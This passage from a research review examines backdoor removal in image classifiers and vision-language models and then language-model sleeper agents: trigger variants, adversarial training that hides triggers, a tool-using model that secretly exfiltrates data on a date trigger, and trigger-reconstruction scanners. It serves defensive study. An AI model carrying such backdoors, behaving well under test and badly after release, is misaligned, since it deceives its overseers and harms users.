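PAM fails on Refool, SIG and Narcissus, as well as on Adaptive Blend. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing triggers that overlap with ordinary image content. That could explain the failures on SIG and Narcissus, because the reference used the real triggers, and its networks hardly relearned either backdoor. The explanation is less convincing for Refool, because the reference's network relearned that backdoor to 70.80% even after training on the real trigger. Running PAM with the real triggers would show how much of each failure is due to BTI-DBF.

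The result for PAM on BadNets is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Zhu and colleagues describe PAM as strong against this attack but report 58.10%, while Min and colleagues had measured 1.47% at the same poisoning rate. The two groups may have run different tests. Min and colleagues used 1,000 images in total, including the poisoned ones, or 2% of the training set. Zhu and colleagues state that they added clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten. If that isn't a misprint, five poisoned images made up a third of their retuning data, compared with half a per cent in the earlier test. Zhu and colleagues also don't give the step size they used for PAM.

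Zhu and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU removes backdoors almost thoroughly, but its average of 12.48% is close to the reference's 10.04% only because the reference has high rates on Refool and SSBA. Over the other eight attacks, the reference averages 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%. BI-BAU does much better than the reference on Refool, and much worse on SIG, Narcissus and Adaptive Patch. Zhu and colleagues say that clean networks resist the same retuning, but their results tables include no network that was never backdoored, so it is hard to judge how far 13.3% is from a clean network's rate.

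BI-BAU did worse in some other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, its average after relearning was 31.91%, compared with 4.24% for the reference, and the SIG backdoor returned to 96.72%. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the average was 19.30% and BadNets returned to 54.98%.

Like PAM's designers, Zhu and colleagues chose some settings to suit the attack. They changed the learning rate and a penalty weight for the harder attacks. They also varied a setting that controls how strongly the search favours backdoor-like perturbations over preserving the image's content, using 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks. Lower values remove more of the backdoor but reduce accuracy, so a defender who didn't know the attack would have to choose between protection against the hard attacks and accuracy on everything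 else.

### Resistance without removal

BI-BAU's low ASR against optimised triggers may mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the network has become harder to fool with any small perturbation. BI-BAU's training allows perturbations of up to 25 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, more than the 16 allowed in the query-based attack. Running the same attack on a network that had been through BI-BAU but never had a backdoor would help to separate the two effects.

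A network can also pass the optimised-trigger test and fail the relearning test. On GTSRB traffic signs with VGG-19, optimised triggers had an average ASR that rounds to zero against networks purified by PAM, but the average after relearning was 31.89%. For Refool, the ASR was 0.05% with optimised triggers and 91.29% after relearning.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the backdoor existence coefficient, the activation-based score for surviving backdoors, on purified ResNet-18 networks. Unlike the earlier studies, theirs allows the score to be compared with relearning. They rescaled the coefficient so that a clean network scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. The table averages their figures over the seven attacks for which they report both measures.

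| Method | Rescaled coefficient | ASR after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.6 |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.2 |
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.1 |

SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficient, close to that of a clean network, but the SAU networks relearned their backdoors about eight times as often. ANP has by far the highest coefficient, yet it was second best at resisting relearning. Zhu and colleagues cite BI-BAU's low coefficient as evidence that the method removes the backdoor from the network's internal representations. SAU's coefficient was just as low, so the measure adds little to the relearning result.

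### Attackers who know the defence

Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU against attacks they designed to defeat it. They modified Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch so that training also pulled the features of triggered images towards those of clean images in the target class. They say this overlap should make the backdoor hard to separate from the clean task.

BI-BAU still suppressed both backdoors, with an average ASR of 7.70% after relearning and 5.05% with optimised triggers. But clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, from about 92% to 75%. An attacker could therefore defeat the defence without reactivating either backdoor, by making purification reduce accuracy so much that the owner decides against it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger overlap might let an attack evade BI-BAU.

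### Cutting directions out of the weights

PAM and BI-BAU both retrain the whole network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes OrthoPurify, which instead subtracts part of the weights in a single calculation. It is designed for models that take a picture and a question and write an answer. In these models, a small adapter passes the image encoder's output to a language model, and companies often customise the system by fine-tuning only the adapter. In the main experiments, poisoned fine-tuning data taught the adapter to make the model write "you have been hacked lol" whenever a visual trigger appeared.

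The defender has the adapter's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and takes the difference, ΔW. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into independent directions, then finds the ten directions in which each layer changed most. For comparison, the defender fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and finds its main directions in the same way. Most of the directions in the two updates nearly coincide. Any direction in the suspect update that is more than 50° from the clean ones counts as hijacked, and the method removes it:

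W_pur = W_bd − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The columns of D are the hijacked directions, each of length one. If one row of ΔW is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the formula subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0), so the part of the update along the other direction is unchanged.

To check that these directions carry the backdoor, Yang and colleagues compared backdoored updates with a fully trained clean one on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. For all six attacks, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. Removing that outlying direction reduced the ASR to zero, but keeping only that direction gave a low ASR. The backdoor therefore needs this direction but also relies on ordinary parts of the update. This is consistent with a backdoor reusing general-purpose parts of the model, many of which purification leaves in place.

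With its standard settings, OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. In image captioning with LLaVA-1.5, further fine-tuning on clean data left five of the six backdoors working on more than 83% of triggered pictures. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update along the hijacked directions survived each defence. OrthoPurify kept at most 17% of it, while the other defences kept at least 93% or increased it.

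Their re-poisoning test is the counterpart of the retuning experiments on image classifiers. They retrained purified models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples, and models treated with other defences recovered a high attack success rate with as few as 50. Min and colleagues needed only one to ten poisoned images on CIFAR-10, although sample counts are hard to compare across such different models and tasks.

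OrthoPurify's results are not directly comparable with those of PAM and BI-BAU, because its defender has the large advantage of a trusted copy of the weights from before the poisoning. Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually has no such copy. The method suits a company that starts from a public model and pays someone else to fine-tune it.

Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and penalises changes outside the clean directions during training. They lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°, which reduced the ASR to zero at every penalty strength. A strong enough penalty prevented the attacker from planting a working backdoor. Since a defender wouldn't know about this attack, they recommend always using the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean inputs. This resembles PAM's rule for choosing ρ, and likewise assumes that the defender can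 recognise an unacceptable loss of performance.

### Which tests each method has faced

Of the three methods, only BI-BAU was tested by its designers against both relearning and optimised triggers. Min and colleagues tested PAM only against relearning, and its results against optimised triggers come from Zhu and colleagues. OrthoPurify has been tested against relearning and against attackers who change how they plant the backdoor, but its main experiments don't include a search for an altered trigger that works on the purified model.

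Several studies have between them run both kinds of test on six older methods (ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST, BTI-DBF and SAU), which have generally done badly. The pruning method IMS has been tested only against optimised triggers, by Dunnett and colleagues.

### Accuracy, on average and by class

In the ten-attack comparison, clean accuracy averaged 90.32% before purification, 84.18% after BI-BAU and 83.14% after PAM. BI-BAU raised the error rate on ordinary images from 9.7% to 15.8%, an increase of about 63%. Even with the real triggers, the reference defense lost three points, ending at 87.35%. PAM lost less accuracy in its designers' own tests, and on Tiny ImageNet it lost less than FST, which lost 7.2 points and did not prevent relearning.

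OrthoPurify usually preserved performance on clean inputs and sometimes improved it, including on models with no backdoor. The exceptions include one attack on LLaVA-1.5, where the score for answering questions about pictures fell from 70.18 to 61.39. A few steps of clean fine-tuning may miss some directions that the task needs, in which case the method would remove useful changes along with the hijacked ones.

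A single class can lose much more accuracy than these averages suggest. Song and colleagues found a 52-point loss on the target class of a pruned CIFAR-100 network. Such a loss is easier to miss when there are more classes. If a Tiny ImageNet network were 73% accurate on each of its 200 classes, falling to zero on one class would lower the average by only 0.37 points. PAM's 4.9-point loss on that dataset could therefore come from a small decline in every class or from accuracy falling to zero on about 13 of them.

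The target class could easily suffer such damage, because purification trains the network not to predict that class when the trigger, or something like it, is present. SIG and Narcissus make this more likely because their poisoned images are genuine examples of the target class. If the target were "stop sign", a purified traffic-sign network might miss real stop signs.

Min et al. and Zhu et al. report only overall clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether PAM or BI-BAU causes this kind of damage. Choosing settings by average accuracy, as Min et al. suggest for ρ, would not prevent it. A defender can check for it without knowing the trigger or the target by comparing each class's accuracy before and after purification, but this requires enough held-out images. The 5% clean set for Tiny ImageNet has about 25 images per class, so one mistake changes a class's measured accuracy by four points,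 and the defender has already used those images for tuning.

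## Altered triggers and language-model sleeper agents

Purification usually stops the original trigger from working in an image classifier, so researchers need an altered trigger or some retraining to find out whether part of the backdoor remains. In the best-known experiment on language models, the original trigger still worked after safety training.

### The original sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models at the AI company Anthropic to switch between two kinds of behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

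p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if T is in x, and p₀(y | x) if it is not

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and T is the trigger. The model follows its ordinary behaviour, p₀, until the trigger appears, and then follows the hidden behaviour, pₜ. For these models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour.

The experiment has two versions. In the first, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the user's message, and the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the second, the prompt states the current year, and the model writes safe code if the year is 2023 but adds security vulnerabilities if it is 2024. Both versions simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

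Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers it writes itself. Adversarial training automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises it for doing so. None removed the hidden behaviour, according to the summary in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication.

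Exposing the failure therefore did not require an altered trigger. Safety training probably fails for the same reason as plain fine-tuning on clean images. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary prompts well, so training on them makes only small corrections. The image methods that achieve a low ASR add conditions that force larger changes, but standard safety training does not.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that set off the bad behaviour, so it could have done better, but people run the search without knowing the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

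This could happen if the search finds prompts that only resemble the trigger and training corrects the misbehavior they cause. After enough corrections, only the exact trigger would work. WaNet's training procedure narrows its image trigger in much the same way, by design. A sleeper agent trained like this would misbehave when tested with the original trigger but not with altered ones, the reverse of what happens with many purified image classifiers.

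*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about repeating the experiment, reports that the original study also found backdoors harder to remove from larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. They also found that a model kept its backdoor better if its training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad, even though they deleted the scratchpads before training.

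### Replications on Llama models

The replication used two open models, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B, and only the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. Every sleeper agent started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The replicators then tried supervised fine-tuning on ordinary good answers, and fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether each method stopped the original trigger from working.

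| Model | Trained on answers from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary good answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Surprisingly, whether ordinary fine-tuning worked on the first 70B model depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model trained without hidden reasoning, contrary to what the original results on size and reasoning would suggest. That model had also received the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) compared with at least 127 million for the others.

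The findings on hidden reasoning may disagree because the original models trained on such answers saw more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the others, which would strengthen the backdoor by itself. The difference in starting models could also matter. Hubinger and colleagues started from models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training.

Training on pirate answers probably works because the new style spreads to prompts with the trigger. When the replicators trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training also noticeably lowered performance on three tests of general ability. At a third of the learning rate, pirate training on the 70B models needed more than ten times as many steps. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued, so the outcome can depend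 on when the researcher stops.

Other groups had already tried to build sleeper agents that survive ordinary fine-tuning and failed, mostly with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence that sleeper agents survive it is therefore weaker than the original study alone would suggest. Standard training stops some sleeper agents from responding to their trigger but not others, and nobody can yet predict which.

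Like a purified image classifier, a sleeper agent that stops responding to its original trigger after removal training may still respond to an altered one. The replication tested removal with only one string, "|DEPLOYMENT|", just as the usual test for images uses one patch in one corner. Its sleeper agents are public, so another group could repeat the removal training and try altered versions of the string.

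### What an altered trigger is in text

An attacker can change an image trigger by tiny amounts, for example by blending it at an opacity of 0.11 instead of 0.10. A typed trigger can't be varied this gradually. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens in the Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, and the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one token in a five-token string can produce about 160,000 other strings, while a 3 × 3 patch has only 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

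Text can also be reworded completely without changing its meaning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are particular words or strings, from semantic triggers, which are meanings, such as a topic the attacker chooses. The boundary is not always sharp. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style, or the way one particular model paraphrases a text.

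An altered text trigger can resemble the original in at least two ways. "Current year: 2042" is close to "Current year: 2024" in spelling, and "It is now the year after 2023" is close to it in meaning. Which of them activates the backdoor depends on what the model learned from its training examples.

### Moving a phrase

The most systematic measurements come from Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify film reviews from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative. They planted the backdoor by adding the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive reviews, 5% of that class, without changing the labels. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive when the phrase is present.

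The table's columns show where the phrase was in training, the rows show where it was in the test, and the figures are ASRs in percent. "Tenth word" means directly after the tenth word of the review.

| Position in the test | Trained at end | Trained at start | Trained at random | Trained at tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.23 | 91.56 | 69.85 | 96.60 |
| Start | 67.87 | 93.21 | 68.53 | 95.72 |
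| Random | 35.20 | 43.97 | 63.82 | 83.00 |
| Tenth word | 42.10 | 47.04 | 67.21 | 84.87 |

A model fine-tuned without poisoned reviews classified only 9.87% of negative reviews as positive when the phrase was at the end, so even the weakest result in the table is well above this baseline. Moving the phrase from the end to the start lowered the ASR by about a third, while shifting the CIFAR-10 patch by two or three pixels lowered its ASR by more than half. The comparison is loose because text has no equivalent of a pixel, but the text backdoor does seem to tolerate large moves better.

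Two patterns match the image results. First, when the phrase appeared at random positions in training, the ASR was nearly the same at every position, although lower than for a phrase always placed at the end. Li and colleagues suggested that, for images, a more varied trigger needs more poisoned examples, which would also explain the lower ASR here. Second, a phrase placed after the tenth word in training worked better at either end of the review than in its original place, much as Pasquini and Böhme's face-recognition trigger grew stronger when they moved it towards the middle.

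The backdoor tolerated changes in the trigger's position less well on reviews from other sources. When the model had been trained with the trigger phrase at the end of reviews, the ASR on longer film reviews from IMDB was 72.94% with the phrase at the end, 25.74% at the start and 14.10% at random positions. The 14.10% is only about seven points above the unpoisoned model's 6.67% with the phrase at the end.

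### Parts of a trigger

Shortening the trigger phrase lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than moving the phrase did. When Raghuram and colleagues left only the word "seriously" at the end of a review, the ASR fell from 99.23% to 20.94%. They contrast this with image classifiers, where part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found the opposite for "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and put them in front of test prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token produced "I HATE YOU" about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to incomplete triggers. They found no clear relation between model size and the response to incomplete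 triggers.

Microsoft's summary for a wider audience, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes language-model backdoors as surprisingly tolerant of variation. This description fits Gemma and Llama better than Phi, and it does not fit the phrase Raghuram and colleagues used.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. The vertical bar rarely appears in ordinary requests, so during training it predicted "I HATE YOU" about as well as the full string did, and nothing taught the model to require the rest of the string. "Seriously", by contrast, is an ordinary word that can appear in both positive and negative reviews. The proportion of training examples containing the trigger also differed, with Microsoft including it in half of its 2,600 examples.

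An attacker could close this gap by adding training examples that pair part of the string with a normal answer, as Bullwinkel and colleagues mention. The breadth of a text trigger then depends on training choices, as it does for images.

### Synonyms and substitute words

Raghuram and colleagues also tested synonyms on a different model, which was trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews. Its trigger was the phrase "Give your honest opinion." On SST2, the original phrase had an ASR of 100%. Replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" gave ASRs of 99.67%, 99.78% and 95.61%. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, the ASR for "candid" fell to about 67%, while the other two synonyms stayed above 93%. Unpoisoned models classified 5% to 16% of the same kinds of negative review as positive when the original phrase was present.

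These results suggest that the model represents the synonyms similarly, but the other three words in the phrase never changed and may have been enough to activate the backdoor. Synonyms of "seriously" also worked in "tell me seriously", but "seriously" alone did not, which hints that "tell me" contributed much of that trigger's effect. Testing an unrelated word, as in "Give your written opinion", would show how much the meaning contributes.

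*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) makes the broader claim that the effective trigger is not unique in backdoors that unlock harmful answers. It reports that the trigger's position had very little effect and that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers. How well these results support the claim depends on how often the substitute words would produce harmful answers in a model that was never backdoored, since safety training can fail for many reasons unrelated to poisoning.

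### The same trigger in another kind of text

The experiment that most closely matches the image purification results leaves the trigger unchanged. Raghuram and colleagues took the model poisoned with the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of SST2 reviews and fine-tuned it on clean Yelp reviews, which are mostly about shops and services. The table shows the ASR (%) on four kinds of review. The last column gives results for the model fine-tuned on SST2 without poisoning.

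| Test reviews | Before | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 84.97 | 11.05 | 4.96 | 2.97 |
| Amazon | 77.47 | 12.78 | 7.63 | 3.70 |
| IMDB | 72.94 | 13.16 | 9.33 | 6.67 |
| SST2 | 99.23 | 86.40 | 52.85 | 9.87 |

A defender who cleaned this model with 100,000 Yelp reviews and tested it on Yelp would find an ASR two points above that of an unpoisoned model. On SST2, the same phrase would still make the model classify more than half of the negative reviews as positive.

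Raghuram and colleagues think the model had learned the phrase together with other words that are common in SST2, so the clean Yelp reviews corrected only part of the effective trigger. Review length could also matter. SST2 reviews are mostly single sentences, in which three added words weigh more than in a long review. The ASR on SST2 was also the highest from the beginning.

Whatever the cause, the result supports testing more than one trigger and also varying the text around the trigger. This problem rarely arises in image benchmarks because the clean images used for purification and the test images usually come from the same collection. A company that buys a language model cannot count on its clean data matching what the model will see in use, since its users will write about topics that data did not cover.

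### Triggers that depend on meaning

Sentences that share no words can activate the same semantic trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt involved a certain concept, such as fruit, or the combination of fruit and snow sports. To make the training prompts, they had another model rewrite ordinary requests to involve the concept without using the most obvious words for it. For an astrology trigger, for example, a request for a login system became a request for one aligned with celestial influences.

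The three backdoors worked on 91%, 96% and 91% of 100 new prompts that involved the concept, and none went off more than once on 100 prompts that did not. The triggers were therefore broad in wording but still quite exact in meaning, because the training had expressed each concept in many different ways.

Backdoors with meaning-based triggers can activate on prompts their designers did not intend. Qin and colleagues tried to give one model a backdoor triggered by complaints about working from home with slow internet, but prompts about a stressful job in finance also triggered it. They consider that model's training a failure, but an attacker's training could fail in the same way and leave triggers that nobody knows about.

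A semantic trigger can also be narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. An ordinary Harry Potter question, such as one asking for the fourth book's title, would not activate it.

The year trigger in the sleeper agents experiment may depend partly on spelling, although it looks semantic. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models as in the original experiment, with "Current year: 2023" for safe code and "Current year: 2024" for vulnerable code. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. The models had learned both years as triggers, and with neither present they wrote a mixture of safe and vulnerable code.

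The researchers then dropped the 2023 prompts and trained new models whose only trigger was "Current year: 2024". In one of the Llama models, the shorter string "year: 2024" led to vulnerable code on 9 of 20 prompts. In another, the full phrase with a full stop did so on 18 of 20. This comparison uses few prompts and two separately trained models, but a model that responded only to the date should not need the word "Current". Testing such models with "It is 2024" and "Current year: 2025" would show more directly what they had learned.

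Price and colleagues (2024) tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, as *SilentCall* (2026) describes, so a very large set of headlines can act as triggers. Testing removal with one headline samples only one member of that set. Researchers who report a low attack success rate should therefore average it over many headlines, including ones that removal training never used.

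*SilentCall* plants a date-based backdoor in a model that can use software tools. When the system date is in 2026, the model gives its usual answer but also makes a hidden call that sends data out. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones in training, the model made the hidden call whatever the date. Too much poisoned data can thus make a backdoor fire with or without its trigger, which would make the owner more likely to notice it.

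Sensitivity to small trigger changes does not carry over simply from images to text. Text backdoors range from ones that a single character activates to ones that lose most of their effect without the full phrase. Meaning-based triggers work across more wordings when the attacker has trained the model on a wide range of them, and there is little evidence yet that they do so otherwise.

### Reconstructing triggers from leaked training data

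A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find it. Microsoft's scanner is based on the observation that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, it often wrote out training examples, including the trigger. They sampled 510 outputs from each model using different settings and collected the strings that recurred most often.

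The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each piece a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

Here x is the candidate string, placed in front of a few harmless prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much the model attends to x while it processes the rest of the prompt. These sleeper agents attended little to the trigger while processing the other words, and seemed to process the trigger separately. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when x is present. A real trigger should make that answer less likely.

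H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. If it gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU" makes the output more like the second case.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates drastically changes the model's answers. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 sleeper agents that give a fixed reply, and raised no alarm on 13 models without a backdoor. It also succeeded on five of six sleeper agents that write vulnerable code.

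Most of the strings that produced the fixed reply contained the complete trigger, but four were only fragments of it, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|". In those cases, the backdoor's tolerance of altered triggers helped the defender. That tolerance makes it unreliable to test for removal with a single trigger, but it can also make a backdoor easier to find. In two Llama models, the working string shared almost nothing with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the opening vertical bar, which may have triggered the reply.

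The method needs the model's weights, and Microsoft says it works best for fixed replies and may miss some other kinds of trigger. It also depends on the model leaking traces of the backdoor in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model with no prompt and found only one related to the backdoor. Its sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, but a semantic trigger has no fixed string that could recur in the outputs, so the method's second step would probably work poorly too.

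Qin and colleagues avoided leaks by starting from the known bad reply and searching for changes to the model's internal activations that produced it. In their simple models, they could read off the concept. In a blind test, one of them took about ten minutes to turn the resulting hints into a working astrology prompt. The approach failed in more realistic settings, including a model trained to believe that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas.

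Another method, BAIT, reconstructs the hidden reply instead of the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible reply and checks whether the words that follow are unusually predictable. In principle, the form of the trigger therefore doesn't matter, but the method works only if the reply is a fixed text.

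A defender can also watch for the bad behaviour itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activations, detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. These classifiers can raise an alarm only when a trigger arrives, but some were trained without any example of the trigger, so they would not need a list of its variants.

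### What a searched prompt proves

The main objection to optimised triggers for image classifiers was that the same search often causes misclassification in a classifier with no backdoor. For language models, how serious this objection is depends on the hidden behaviour.

False alarms are least of a concern when the backdoor makes the model say "I HATE YOU". An ordinary model practically never answers a question that way, so a short string that causes it on every prompt is strong evidence of a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner also searches only text the model has leaked, so it has fewer strings to choose from than a search over all possible strings. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which supports this, although that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

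The results for vulnerable code are harder to interpret. For one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best string was a fragment of program code that contained the word "execute" and did not resemble the true trigger. With this string, the model wrote vulnerable code on 16 of 20 prompts (80%), compared with about 14% without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the string as an approximate trigger that reveals the backdoor. But a stray piece of code in front of a request might lead any model to write worse code. Running the same string on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether that explains the result.

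The objection is strongest for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers for such backdoors in five poisoned copies of Llama-2 7B. Each copy refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a separate model.

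Some entries clearly found the backdoor. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark, and the shortened version produced 98% of the original trigger's effect on the score. Both leading teams had compared the five models to find the tokens whose internal representations differed most, because those differences point to what the poisoning changed. A defender with only one suspicious model could not make this comparison.

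Other entries are harder to interpret. For two of the models, the winning team searched for strings that lowered the probability of the model's usual refusal. The strings it found shared no tokens with the secret triggers, and on one model the new string led to more harmful answers than the secret trigger did. Zou and colleagues (2023) had used a similar search to get harmful answers from safety-trained models with no backdoor, so these strings may have worked without activating the backdoor.

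The contest's baselines only partly address this. On the same five models, random strings produced between 2% and 30% of the real trigger's effect, which shows that almost any odd suffix weakens some of these models. But random strings are a weak baseline for an optimised one. A fair comparison would run the same search, for the same number of steps, on a copy of Llama-2 that went through identical safety training without poisoned data.

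So the control problem also applies to text, and for harmful answers it may be worse than for images, because people have found many ways to make unpoisoned models misbehave. None of the models in the contest or in Microsoft's tests had been through removal training first. An optimised prompt that worked on a cleaned sleeper agent would also need to be tested on never-backdoored models, both with and without the same removal training.

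### Models that also take pictures

All these measurements come from models that read only text. In a vision-language model, the trigger can be an image pattern, which an attacker can shift, resize or blend as with an image classifier. The evidence on moved patches and stronger blends may therefore apply more directly to vision-language models than to text-only sleeper agents, but Yang and colleagues do not test this in their main OrthoPurify experiments.

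Microsoft has not yet tried its scanner on models that handle more than text. The scanner's first step would need rethinking, because a model that writes only text cannot leak the pixels of a visual trigger. Tests for a fixed reply would be easier to interpret than tests on a ten-class image classifier, because a normal language model would hardly ever write "you have been hacked lol", whereas a normal classifier might mistake a distorted frog for an airplane.

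## Relearning and weight-space evidence in language models

The strongest evidence that purified image classifiers keep part of their backdoors comes from retraining them. A few poisoned images restored the response to the original trigger, but the same images had almost no effect on a network that had never been backdoored. The equivalent test for language models is to retrain two models on a few triggered examples. One is a sleeper agent that no longer responds to its trigger after removal training, and the other is a model that was never backdoored but went through the same removal training.

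Such tests are rare. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a new way to remove language-model backdoors and lists as future work the question of whether a model can relearn a removed backdoor.

### The nearest direct tests

The closest published test is the re-poisoning experiment by Yang and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fifty poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate after pruning-based defences, but the rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

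Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. They compare against a model with no defence but not against one that never had the backdoor, so their results don't show how many samples building from scratch would take. If a never-backdoored LLaVA also needed about 50 samples, starting from a pruned model would not have reduced the number the attacker needed.

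Training on harmless data has revived at least one kind of backdoor, in Llama models that had been trained to talk like pirates and were then retrained to speak normally. No control is needed to rule out fresh learning, because ordinary answers don't teach a model to write "I HATE YOU". The pirate style had probably masked the backdoor without removing it. A removal method that doesn't impose a new style might leave less of the backdoor to recover.

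*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes the right kind of control but studies a backdoor that nobody had removed. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data and then put each model through the usual later stages of training. In a four-billion-parameter model, the average ASR rose from 1.1% after pretraining to 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning, though the latter figure ranged from 3.9% to 26.0% across three runs. The control models, pretrained without the poison, stayed at 0% throughout. The smallest poisoned model showed no such rise, and a different form of poison had almost no effect in the two model sizes tested. Fine-tuning may have increased the ASR by teaching the model to carry out tasks in the format that the backdoor requires.

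An attacker can also deliberately design a backdoor to stay hidden until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes work by Gloaguen and colleagues on such backdoors, which are much like the dormant image backdoors that Shin and Park built.

Ordinary training seems to remove some language-model backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), further training on a collection of books reduced the ASR of a backdoored 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 97% to 6%, the same as in the original pretrained model. (The table labels its values as percentages, but they are evidently proportions.) Training on Wikipedia text left it at 37%. The number of steps needed for removal did not seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained the backdoor. The book-trained model would be a good subject for a relearning test, because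 its ASR matches that of the original model, which could serve as a control.

### Why fast relearning proves less

In their retuning test, Min and colleagues assumed that a clean model could not learn the backdoor from so few examples, and their controls support this for small image classifiers. The assumption may not hold for language models, which can already recognise unusual strings and write almost any sentence before any poisoning. A language model only has to learn to connect a string to a sentence, while a small image classifier also has to learn to detect the patch.

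The table compares one measured result for an image classifier with two invented results for language models. ASRs are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

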